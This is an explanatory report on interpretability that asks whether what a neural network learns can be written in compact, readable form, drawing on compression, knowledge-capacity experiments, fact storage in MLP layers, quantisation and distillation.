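# Can what a neural network has learned be written in a compact, standard, readable form?

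## What is being asked, and the argument for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. An automatic procedure called training sets those constants from examples, and the result may be a program that recognises faces, plays Go or writes essays. Everything the network has learned is stored in the constants, but a person who opens the file sees only a long list of decimals and can't tell from it what the network has learned. It is an open question in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, whether the same content could be written in another form. People hope for a form that is shorter than the list, readable, the same for every network that learned the same thing, and more exact than a description in English.

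Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can define an image-recognition network in under 100 lines of code, which students learn to follow. After training, the same network consists of millions of numbers. Researchers can inspect every number, so in one sense the description is complete, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording allow that an "intermediate language" for trained networks may eventually be found, but they are not hopeful that descriptions in it would be short.

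### Weights, activations and layers

Training sets a network's constants, called weights or parameters, which then stay fixed. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, puts the number of weights at "millions to trillions". When the network processes an input, it also computes numbers called activations, which change with every input.

A neuron is the basic unit of computation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In most modern networks, its output, called its activation, is a graded number, often zero below the threshold and increasing with the sum above it. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights without anyone choosing them individually. It starts with random weights, feeds the network some examples, measures how far the outputs are from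 the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this process many times with the updated weights.

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token's position a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back to them, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is and brings in a weighted mix of the information in their lists. The second, usually called the MLP, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability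 for every possible next token.

A network's weights encode a function, which is only the pairing of inputs with outputs. They do so by carrying out a computation, the steps that lead from input to output, and very different steps can produce the same function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and then subtract twelve. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

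### One rule, written three ways

A unit with three inputs, each either 0 or 1, might fire when x1 + x2 + x3 exceeds 1.5. One input alone gives a sum of 1 and any two give 2, so the unit fires when at least two inputs are on. If the weights change to 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 and the threshold stays the same, the rule does not change, because the largest weight alone is still below 1.5 and the two smallest add up to 2.0. Infinitely many sets of weights encode this rule, since any three will do as long as none exceeds 1.5 and every two add up to more than 1.5.

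The unit can be written as three weights and a threshold, which take 64 bits at 16 bits each. A machine can run these numbers directly, and they also determine what the unit does when its inputs are not exactly 0 or 1. When all three inputs are one half, the unit with equal weights gets a total of 1.5, which does not exceed the threshold, while the unit with unequal weights gets 1.65 and fires. But the numbers don't show that the two units do the same job on the inputs they normally get.

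As a formal rule, both units become "2 of {x1, x2, x3}". Three on-off inputs have eight possible patterns and therefore 256 possible rules, so a code agreed beforehand can specify this one in eight bits. A machine can still run the rule, and two people can compare their versions symbol by symbol. The rule assumes on-off inputs, so it leaves out how the units behave at one half.

Unlike the other two, an English sentence can state what the inputs mean. Anyone can understand "The alarm sounds when at least two of the three sensors detect smoke." But English can also be vague. "When a couple of the sensors detect smoke" doesn't specify whether three sensors count or how much smoke is enough. Someone has to settle what such a sentence means before any procedure can check it against the weights.

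Researchers have extracted rules of this kind from real networks. Towell and Shavlik's 1991 paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a method for finding them and illustrates it on a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the inputs, A, C and F, have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1. The method groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1. It then discards groups that cannot affect the outcome. The four weak inputs are discarded here because adding all of them to one strong input gives only 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two strong inputs give 12.2 on their own. After readjusting the thresholds, the method writes what remains as the rule "if 2 of {A C F} then Z".

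Towell and Shavlik applied the method to networks that classify stretches of DNA. From one network of 3,000 connections they got about a dozen rules, which they admit are murky but which are far easier to follow than the network. The rules made no more errors on new examples than the networks had. But Towell and Shavlik had set the networks' starting weights by translating a biologist's rules, so the units already had meanings before training, and training did not change those meanings much. Their method does not work on networks that start from random weights, as nearly every network in use today does.

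### What compilers have and networks lack

Software has had a form like this for decades. A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which a processor runs. Most compilers first translate the source code into an intermediate representation, a language that isn't tied to any particular source language or processor. With it, ten languages and ten processors need twenty translators instead of a hundred. The intermediate representation must also preserve everything the source code prescribes, because the machine code has to do exactly that.

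LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, has an intermediate representation in three equivalent forms: one in the compiler's memory, one as a compact binary file, and one as readable text. The same content can therefore be exact, runnable and legible at once. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extends the comparison to networks. He compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the machine's memory. Interpretability, in this analogy, is reverse engineering: recovering something readable from the compiled program.

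The analogy is weakest at the start. A compiler works from source code that a person wrote, with variables that the person named. A trained network has no such source, only the code that trained it, which contains nothing about cats or Go. Lillicrap and Kording propose a demanding test for an intermediate language: a programmer should be able to use it to write a strong Go network without training it.

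Neural networks already have something called an intermediate representation. ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, is an open file format that lets developers build a network in one software framework and run it in another, or on different hardware. An ONNX file contains metadata, an ordered list of operations, and the weights as arrays of numbers. The format is standard, so any compatible program can open the file, but the weights are still an unreadable list of decimals. Two networks that learned the same rule with different weights also have different files.

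### Five tests

Five tests distinguish proposals for a better form by what they deliver. A form can pass any four of these tests and fail the fifth.

A form is compact if its description length, the number of bits needed to state it exactly in an agreed language, is less than that of the weights. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calculates description lengths for a toy network that classifies animals and colours, counting 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in its diagram. The total falls from 2,096 bits to 1,824 and then to 1,744 as the diagram gets simpler, partly through cutting a wire between the animal pathway and the colour output. A form can fail this test alone. Suppose a network has memorised a telephone directory and has barely enough weights to hold it. An alphabetical list of names and numbers is readable, covers everything and describes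 the lookup that the network performs, but it is no shorter than the weights because telephone numbers follow no pattern that could be used to shorten it.

A standard form comes out the same for any two networks that learned the same thing. A shared language does not guarantee this, because it can allow several ways to write the same thing. LLVM's manual shows three ways to multiply a number by 8: multiply it, shift its binary digits three places left, or double it three times. Likewise, "at least two of the three inputs are on" and "at most one of the three inputs is off" are both short, clear and correct accounts of the same unit. Such matches are hard to spot in a description a million lines long. What counts as having learned the same thing is also partly a choice. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal criterion for when two interpretations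 are equivalent, and defines a task as a chosen subset of inputs, so two networks may match on one task and differ elsewhere.

In this report, a form is readable if a person can use it to predict what the network will do. This follows Sharkey and colleagues, who define understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as control. The feeling of having understood does not count. Suppose someone finds the shortest program that carries out a network's computation, breaks any ties by a fixed rule, and compresses the text. The result is compact, standard, exact and complete, but it isn't readable because it looks like random characters.

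Older and newer work differ most on the test of faithfulness. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) lists fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility as the criteria then in general use for rules taken from networks. Fidelity meant that the rules gave the same outputs as the network. If f_N is the network's function, f_R that of the rules and h the correct answer, then fidelity is 1 − P(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)) and accuracy is 1 − P(f_R(x) ≠ h(x)), with x drawn from a set of test examples. The two conflict wherever the network is wrong, because the rules cannot match both the network and the correct answer. Zhou concludes that rules which outperform their network do not help someone who wants to know how the network works. Towell and Shavlik, by contrast, counted it as a strength that their DNA rules did as well as the networks or better.

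Matching a neural network's outputs is no longer enough to explain it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, requires that an explanation "track the computation actually used by the model". For example, a network might handle three on-off inputs by storing eight separate answers, one for each pattern. The rule "at least two of the three inputs are on" is short and readable and gives the right output every time, but the network doesn't count its inputs. If someone retrains or damages the network, one stored answer can go wrong while the other seven stay right, and a person who believed the rule would have no reason to expect that.

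The last test is completeness, which means the form must cover all of the network's behaviour. Suppose the two-of-three unit has a fourth input, with a weight of −5, that is on once in a million cases. The old rule still describes how the other three inputs combine, and it will pass almost any trial, but the unit stays silent whenever the fourth input is on. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a minimal explanation can omit variables that matter on rare inputs. Current practice includes similar tests. The criteria in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, include faithfulness, completeness, stability across random seeds and whether people can understand and use the result.

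*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would equal the original model. In one sense this is right, since the explanation would have to run as the network runs. But that equivalence does not by itself rule out a readable form, because LLVM's text and binary versions are equal in the same sense, and people can read the text version. The argument does count against compactness, since any detail that affects the network's behaviour has to appear somewhere in the description.

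### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a form that passes all five tests can be set out as follows.

1. What a network has learned takes far fewer bits than its weights.
2. It can be moved out of the weights with little loss.
3. Networks that learned the same thing can be brought to one form.
4. That form divides into parts that people can name and that do the work.
5. The parts combine into a whole that can still be read.

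All five premises hold in at least one case. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle, a ball and a wall of bricks. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated those weights into Python code that matched the network in every game state. Two agents that worked from the weights without running the network also found that it had no connection to the bricks. But here too, the weights were written from a plan. Astra had set only 4% of them, some as large as 1,000, whereas a network trained on the game in the ordinary way used nearly all of its weights, and none reached 9. The premises are in doubt for networks trained in the ordinary way.

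Lillicrap and Kording give the main reason to doubt premise 1. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can always avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody has found such a set for Go, where any small number of rules leaves out a great deal that further rules would add. Much everyday knowledge is like this too. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No principle generates these facts, so a network that knows them has to store them. Still, premise 1 requires only that the knowledge be much smaller than the weights, and a network could use far more bits to store the facts about balloons than those facts require. The argument seems stronger against premise 5, because a billion bits of irreducible fact is too much for anyone to read, even if the weights took a trillion.

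Premise 2 is that someone can also find the short description, which does not follow from its existence. Zhou notes a theoretical result that extracting rules from trained networks is in many cases NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. This result concerns worst cases, and the networks that training produces may be easier.

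As for premise 3, two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, even on the same data. Some of the difference is trivial, since swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. If all the differences were trivial, a standard form would mostly require agreeing on conventions, such as an order for the neurons. But if the two networks used different methods, as a person and a transformer do for clock arithmetic, faithful descriptions of them would have to differ.

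Olah's analogy applies most directly to premise 4. The line "y = x + 5" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Likewise, a reader can't interpret a weight without knowing what the activations at its two ends stand for, so the reader must first divide the activations into pieces that make sense separately. Many neurons are unsuitable as pieces since they respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). The premise also requires that the parts carry out the model's computation. Goodfire argues that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into nameable features, fall short here because they decode what passes through the model without describing the model itself.

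Premise 5 can fail even when every part has a clear name, if there are too many parts or they interact in too many ways. Olah is fairly optimistic, pointing out that compiled operating systems are also very large and that people often understand them eventually. But he expects networks to be at least as hard to understand, and warns against hoping for a short explanation.

### Why people want it

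The most pressing use of a readable description is to check that a model will not behave dangerously in situations its developers never tried. Testing alone cannot establish this, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the input. Programmers face the same problem and get around it by reading the code, which, as Olah observes, describes the program's behaviour on all inputs without listing them. Of all the uses, this one needs the most complete description, because the inspector is looking for dangerous behaviour that may appear only once in a million cases, and an incomplete description is most likely to leave out such rare behaviour.

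Editing a model requires a less complete description. Sharkey and colleagues list modifying a model's internal mechanisms among the field's goals, alongside monitoring and prediction. Someone who wants to correct one false belief in a model can work from a partial description, but it must be faithful, because editing a mechanism that the network does not use will change nothing or change the wrong thing.

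The remaining hope is to learn from networks what people do not yet know. If a network predicts protein structures better than any human method, it presumably represents something about proteins that biologists could use. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and taught them to chess experts. A single readable concept is useful for this purpose even if the rest of the network stays opaque. Faithfulness to the network also matters less, because by Zhou's reasoning, someone who wants to learn about the world should prefer rules that correct the network's mistakes over rules that reproduce them.

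## How short a description of a network's knowledge can be

Premise 1 is that what a network has learned takes far fewer bits to state than its weights do. Testing this requires a measure of the fewest bits that could state something in any form. Mathematicians have had such a measure, Kolmogorov complexity, since the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. It is written K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is the machine or programming language that runs it. At worst, a program written in one language needs an interpreter in front of it to run in another, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed constant (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

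The length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound on the string's complexity, but no procedure computes the exact value for every string. Running every shorter program to see whether one prints the string does not always give an answer, because some programs never stop and no general test can tell them from slow ones. In practice, researchers use the best compression they have, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues do in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). A network may have a shorter description even if nobody manages to compress it further.

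Lossless compression gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of a network's weights. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) compresses the weights of language models from 16 bits each to an average of about 11, or about 70% of their original size, and recovers every weight exactly. Eight of the 16 bits give a weight's order of magnitude, and most trained weights have similar magnitudes, so using shorter codes for the common ones saves space. But many different sets of weights compute the same function, so the shortest description of what a network has learned may be much shorter than any encoding of its weights.

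### Facts and procedures

How short the description can be depends on what the network learned. One example is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Its full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log2 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The line of Python `[(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]` produces the whole table in 51 characters, or 408 bits at 8 bits per character.

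Suppose someone fills a table of the same size with random numbers. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program that saves more than c bits. Fewer than one random table in a million can be shortened by more than 20 of its 87,000 bits. What a network has learned can be written very compactly if it learned addition, but if it learned the random table, the description can't be much shorter than the table itself, although the network's weights may take up several times as many bits.

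Song and Ye ran a similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). They trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the division table modulo a prime. They also trained the same architecture on random answers and found that it could memorise 0.785 bits per weight. For the prime 113, the answers in half the table take about 43,000 bits, so memorising them should require about 55,000 weights. For both 113 and 139, the smallest networks that got nearly everything right had slightly fewer weights than memorising was estimated to need. That difference is small, given that the capacity figure is itself an estimate. These networks were also right on the half of the table left out of training, which is better evidence that they had learned a procedure, because a memorised list would not cover that half. They still used tens of thousands of weights for a rule that can be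 written in one line.

Some networks memorise their training examples first and only much later, often abruptly, start getting unseen cases right, which researchers call grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), estimates of the network's description length typically fall during grokking, as one would expect if a rule replaces a list of memorised examples.

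Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same difference in large language models. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year in which an obscure institution opened. A model that can infer only that the year lies between 1500 and 2025 must store about nine bits to know the answer. Across 93 models of known size, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. On ordinary benchmarks, newer models match older ones several times their size. If factual recall followed that trend, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li had dropped questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right,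 which probably makes the link between size and recall look tidier than it is. The lack of improvement over time is harder to explain that way. It suggests that better training packs skills into fewer weights but does little to reduce the number needed for facts.

### How many bits of fact a network holds

To measure how much factual knowledge a network stores, researchers need to know exactly how much its training data contained. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li therefore used invented people, each with a name and randomly drawn attributes: one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. One bit of knowledge halves the number of possibilities, so a birth city is worth log2 200, or 7.6 bits, and a whole person about 47.6 bits without the name. They turned these facts into short English biographies, trained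 language models on them from scratch, and calculated from the models' predictions how much uncertainty remained. A model scores the full 7.6 bits for a birth city if it gives the right one a probability of 1, and zero if it gives all 200 the same probability.

After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models held about 2 bits per weight, across many sizes and several architectures. After seeing each fact 100 times, they held about 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

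Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every token carried 11 bits and no pattern connected one with the next. They counted how many fewer bits it takes to write out the training data for someone who has the model. As they enlarged the dataset, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

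In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a dataset. A fact counted as learned only if the model's first choice was correct. The facts were random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France). The researchers tuned the training settings carefully and showed the network every fact up to 40,000 times. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits at 14 bits per fact. The smallest network that learned it had about 321,000 weights, so it stored about 2.2 bits per weight. Nearly all of those weights were in the table that gives each entity its own list of numbers. When the facts followed a pattern, for instance when every relation held in both directions, a smaller network was enough.

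For a network of a billion 16-bit weights, these rates imply the following totals.

| What the bits state | Bits per weight | Total for a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weights as stored | 16 | 2 GB |
| The same weights, recoded without loss | about 11 | 1.4 GB |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 MB |
| Random triples (Basareh and colleagues) | 2.04 to 2.19 | 255 to 274 MB |
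| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 250 MB |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 125 MB |

At 2 bits per weight, such a network holds about 40 million of the invented people. If it is full of unrelated facts that it has seen often, a list of them could be roughly four to eight times shorter than the weights, but not much shorter than that. Premise 1 holds in this case, but "far fewer bits" overstates the gap. Training does not find the best possible weights, so the true capacities may be higher, which would narrow the gap further. Song and Ye's 0.785 shows how much capacity varies with the architecture and the training.

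Two networks that have learned the same facts about 40 million people can still respond differently to a misspelt name or a nonsensical question. A complete description, in the sense of the five tests, would have to cover these responses as well as the facts. None of these experiments measures how many bits that would take.

### How a layer stores facts

Earlier research located much of a transformer's factual knowledge in its MLP blocks. Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), work out how one block can hold many facts at once. They treat a fact as a pair of vectors, or lists of numbers: a key, such as the vector for "France", and a value, such as the vector for "Paris". The simplest store is a grid of weights W that adds up one product for each fact:

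W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

Here k_i is a key and v_i is its value. Multiplying W by a query q gives Σ v_i ⟨k_i, q⟩, the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the query. Suppose the store contains France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, each key has similarity 1 with itself, and the two keys have similarity 0.2 with each other. The query "France" then returns Paris plus 0.2 times Tokyo. The model chooses the word whose vector best matches this result, which will be Paris unless the vectors for the two cities are nearly alike. With thousands of facts, the unwanted contributions, known as cross-talk, add up and can outweigh the right answer.

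An MLP block reduces cross-talk by transforming the keys before it compares them. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a shorter account of the work, Garcia, Liu and colleagues give this construction:

MLP(x) = B φ(x), with φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx) and B = (1/F) Σ v_f(i) φ(k_i)ᵀ

A and G are grids of random numbers, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, F is the number of facts, and f(i) picks out the value that goes with key i. The block needs no training, because anyone with the list of facts can calculate B directly. It needs on the order of F log F weights. No design can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because there are F^F ways to assign F values to F keys, and a store that can handle all of them needs F log2 F bits. The constant matters in practice, since blocks trained in the usual way hold the same facts with 6 to 10 times fewer weights than the basic construction.

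Each weight in B is a sum with a contribution from every fact, so no single weight holds the fact about France, and inspecting the weights one by one would teach a reader nothing. Yet the block has an exact and readable description: the list of facts, the vectors for the words, the formula and the seed that generated the random numbers. This description can also be used to edit the facts. In small transformers built to recall facts, Garcia and colleagues replaced the block with one calculated from a revised list. This changed the intended facts and left the others almost untouched, while the scores of earlier editing methods fell as low as about 30% when a tenth of the facts had to change.

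Nobody has a list of the facts that a trained language model has learned. Garcia and colleagues prove that any block of this type is exactly equal to a memory of key and value products, after a correction for overlap between the transformed keys. But the theorem holds for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, with the block's own outputs as the values, so it can't be used to identify the facts the network learned. They say that how to extract knowledge from pretrained models is still an open question.

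### Spare bits in the weights

If a 16-bit weight holds only two to four bits of fact, we should be able to discard much of its precision without losing any facts. Quantisation does this by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Allen-Zhu and Li found that trained models lost no measurable knowledge when rounded to 8 bits per weight, even if they were already storing as much as they could. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity from 2 bits per weight to 0.7, although 4 bits are in principle enough to hold 2.

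In *Linger and Lose* (2026), Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the biography test with models that used coarse weights throughout training. At three of four sizes, 8-bit models kept more than 90% of the knowledge of an equivalent 16-bit model, and at the largest size they kept 75%. Ternary models, whose main weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, kept 36% at 2.5 million weights and 6% at 50 million. Little of this loss showed in perplexity, the usual measure of quality, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. At 25 million weights, the ternary model had lost 91% of the knowledge, but its perplexity was only 1.58 times higher.

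Much of this loss came from unstable training rather than a lack of capacity. The larger ternary models first learned the facts and then lost most of them, and a different schedule for the size of the training steps raised their final capacity 2.7-fold at 25 million weights and 4.3-fold at 50 million. So a failed compression is weak evidence that the discarded bits were necessary. A compression that appears to succeed also needs checking, because a model can still write fluently after losing knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small, heavily quantised models still write rare words that they can no longer define.

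Other methods reduce the number of weights. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that hardly affect the output, and distillation, covered in the next section, trains a smaller network to imitate the old one. Based on distillation results, Lillicrap and Kording concluded in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, could not readily go below about 100,000 weights. AlexNet, one such network, has about 60 million, several hundred times as many. That reduction is much larger than the biography experiments would allow, probably because AlexNet stored far fewer unrelated facts than it could have.

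The smallest figures come from low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves a trained model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues took a model with 7.6 billion weights and trained a correction of 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained. Learning from worked solutions required corrections 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. The researchers argue that this is because a model trained on worked solutions has to learn every detail of the wording, whereas a reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt.

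The 26 bytes describe the improved model only to someone who already has the original, so this doesn't mean that mathematical reasoning fits into 26 bytes. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, K(new | old) is small, but K(new) may be as large as K(old). Most of the skill was presumably already in the 7.6 billion weights, and the correction made the model use it.

None of these smaller networks is easier to read. The 13 numbers multiply fixed random matrices, so they mean nothing individually. An 8-bit weight is as hard to interpret as a 16-bit one, because rounding does not reveal what the activations it connects represent. Lillicrap and Kording observe that even networks for recognising handwritten digits, which are trivial by current standards, are hard to compress into a form that people can read. Compression can even make a network harder to interpret. Paudel and Sheshappanavar cite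 Duan (2026), in which quantisation improved a model's perplexity but degraded its interpretable features.

### The training recipe as a description

The training code, the data and the random seed together give another exact description of any trained network, because running the code again with every rounding step identical produces the same weights. For some networks this description is very short. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm that is simple to describe. By Kolmogorov's measure, its large set of weights therefore contains little more information than a short program. For language models, this description is no shorter than the weights. Morris and colleagues cite a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 GB and whose training text takes up about 7 TB, over 200 times as much.

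Lillicrap and Kording argue that the recipe is nevertheless what people can understand. The architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error fit into a few equations. Someone who knows them can change them and build other networks, whereas a finished set of weights is of little use outside its own task. They concede that the data are hard to understand, since a person who was told every image and label in a dataset would still not grasp the whole. They apply the same argument to brains, which also learn from a complicated world. Some neuroscientists hope to summarise a brain as physicists summarise a gas, using measures such as temperature and pressure instead of the motion of each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the comparison, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the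 animal's whole life.

Their argument explains how a network came to be as it is, but it doesn't provide a readable description, one that lets a person predict what the network will do. AlphaZero's recipe reveals almost nothing about what the network learned. The only general way to use the recipe to find out which move AlphaZero will play is to run the entire training, which produces the weights again.

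A modified definition of description length captures this difference by limiting the time a program may take. For data D and a time limit T, *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives the definition, due to Finzi and colleagues, as

MDL_T(D) = min { ℓ(P) + E[−log2 p_P(D)] }

where the minimum is over programs P that finish within T. The term ℓ(P) is the length of the program, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. If D is the network's behaviour and T is shorter than the training run, the recipe no longer qualifies. The one-line program for addition modulo 113 does, under almost any limit. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information for an observer with limited time, even though in Kolmogorov's sense it creates almost none.

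Lillicrap and Kording treat two different cases together. The facts about balloons cannot be derived from anything shorter, no matter how much computation is used. Good play in Go follows from the rules, so it has a short description, but the only known one takes an enormous amount of computation to use. The weights of a network that plays Go give an upper bound on the length of the shortest description that is also quick to use, but nobody knows how much shorter that description could be.

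## Distillation: moving knowledge into smaller networks, rules and equations

Premise 2 is that we can move what a network has learned out of its weights with little loss. The main evidence comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student can be a smaller network, a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argue that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could take another form. They prefer to think of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different model could also compute. On this view premise 2 is fairly easy to satisfy, because it doesn't matter how the teacher arrives at its outputs, although a faithful description would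 have to cover that too.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A network that sorts images into classes first computes a score for each class. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for class i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

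Hinton and colleagues point out that a network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. For example, the teacher might give a photograph of a car a score of 10 for car, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot.

| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
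| Teacher at T = 4 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

A student trained only on the right answer learns that the photograph shows a car. The teacher's probabilities also show that the car looks more like a truck than like a carrot. For a second photograph, of a bright orange car, the teacher's scores for car, truck and carrot might be 10, 0 and 4. The right answer is the same for both photographs, but the truck and carrot probabilities have changed places, which gives the student information about how the pictures differ.

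In training, both models process the same image at the same temperature, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. The divergence is zero when they agree exactly. Suppose the student gives the first photograph the scores 7.5, 0 and 0, so that it recognises the car but treats truck and carrot as equally likely. The divergence is 0.002 at a temperature of 1 and 0.026 at a temperature of 4. The higher temperature makes the student's error about twelve times as costly, which is why Hinton and colleagues use it. Training then shifts the student's weights to reduce the divergence, over many images. When the right answers are available, the full loss is usually

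L = T² · D(p ‖ q) − λ ln q_right

where q_right is the probability that the student gives the right answer at a temperature of 1, and λ is a small weight. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients that high temperatures produce.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on the correct answers made 146. When the smaller network learned from the large one at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised a single constant, its bias towards answering "3". It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

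### How much of a language model survives

For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, and the teacher gives a probability for each one at every position. Developers often train the student on text the teacher has written instead. This takes fewer resources, but the text contains only the tokens the teacher chose, not the probabilities.

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion weights, into several smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a score of 72.6% for a student with 32 billion weights, which is about nine-tenths of the teacher's score with a twentieth of the weights. The student started from an existing language model, so it presumably had some of the ability already.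 But the teacher also contributed, since a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher did significantly worse on every benchmark.

Smaller students lose more accuracy, especially on hard problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that a student with 32 billion weights scored 91.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while one with 1.5 billion scored 81.8%. On AIME, a harder set, their scores were 83.3% and 40.0%. The AIME figures are rough, since each problem is worth more than three percentage points and a student with 7 billion weights scored slightly below the smallest one.

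A fairer measure is the share of the gap that distillation closes between the teacher and a student-sized model trained without a teacher. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports prediction error on web text for three model families, and by those figures distillation closed 88% of the gap for OLMo-2, 81% for Qwen-3 and only 17% for Pythia. The share also depends on the task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with 600 million weights closed 58% of the gap in the quality of news summaries, but about a third of the gap in classifying articles. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, because a more capable teacher is harder for the student to imitate.

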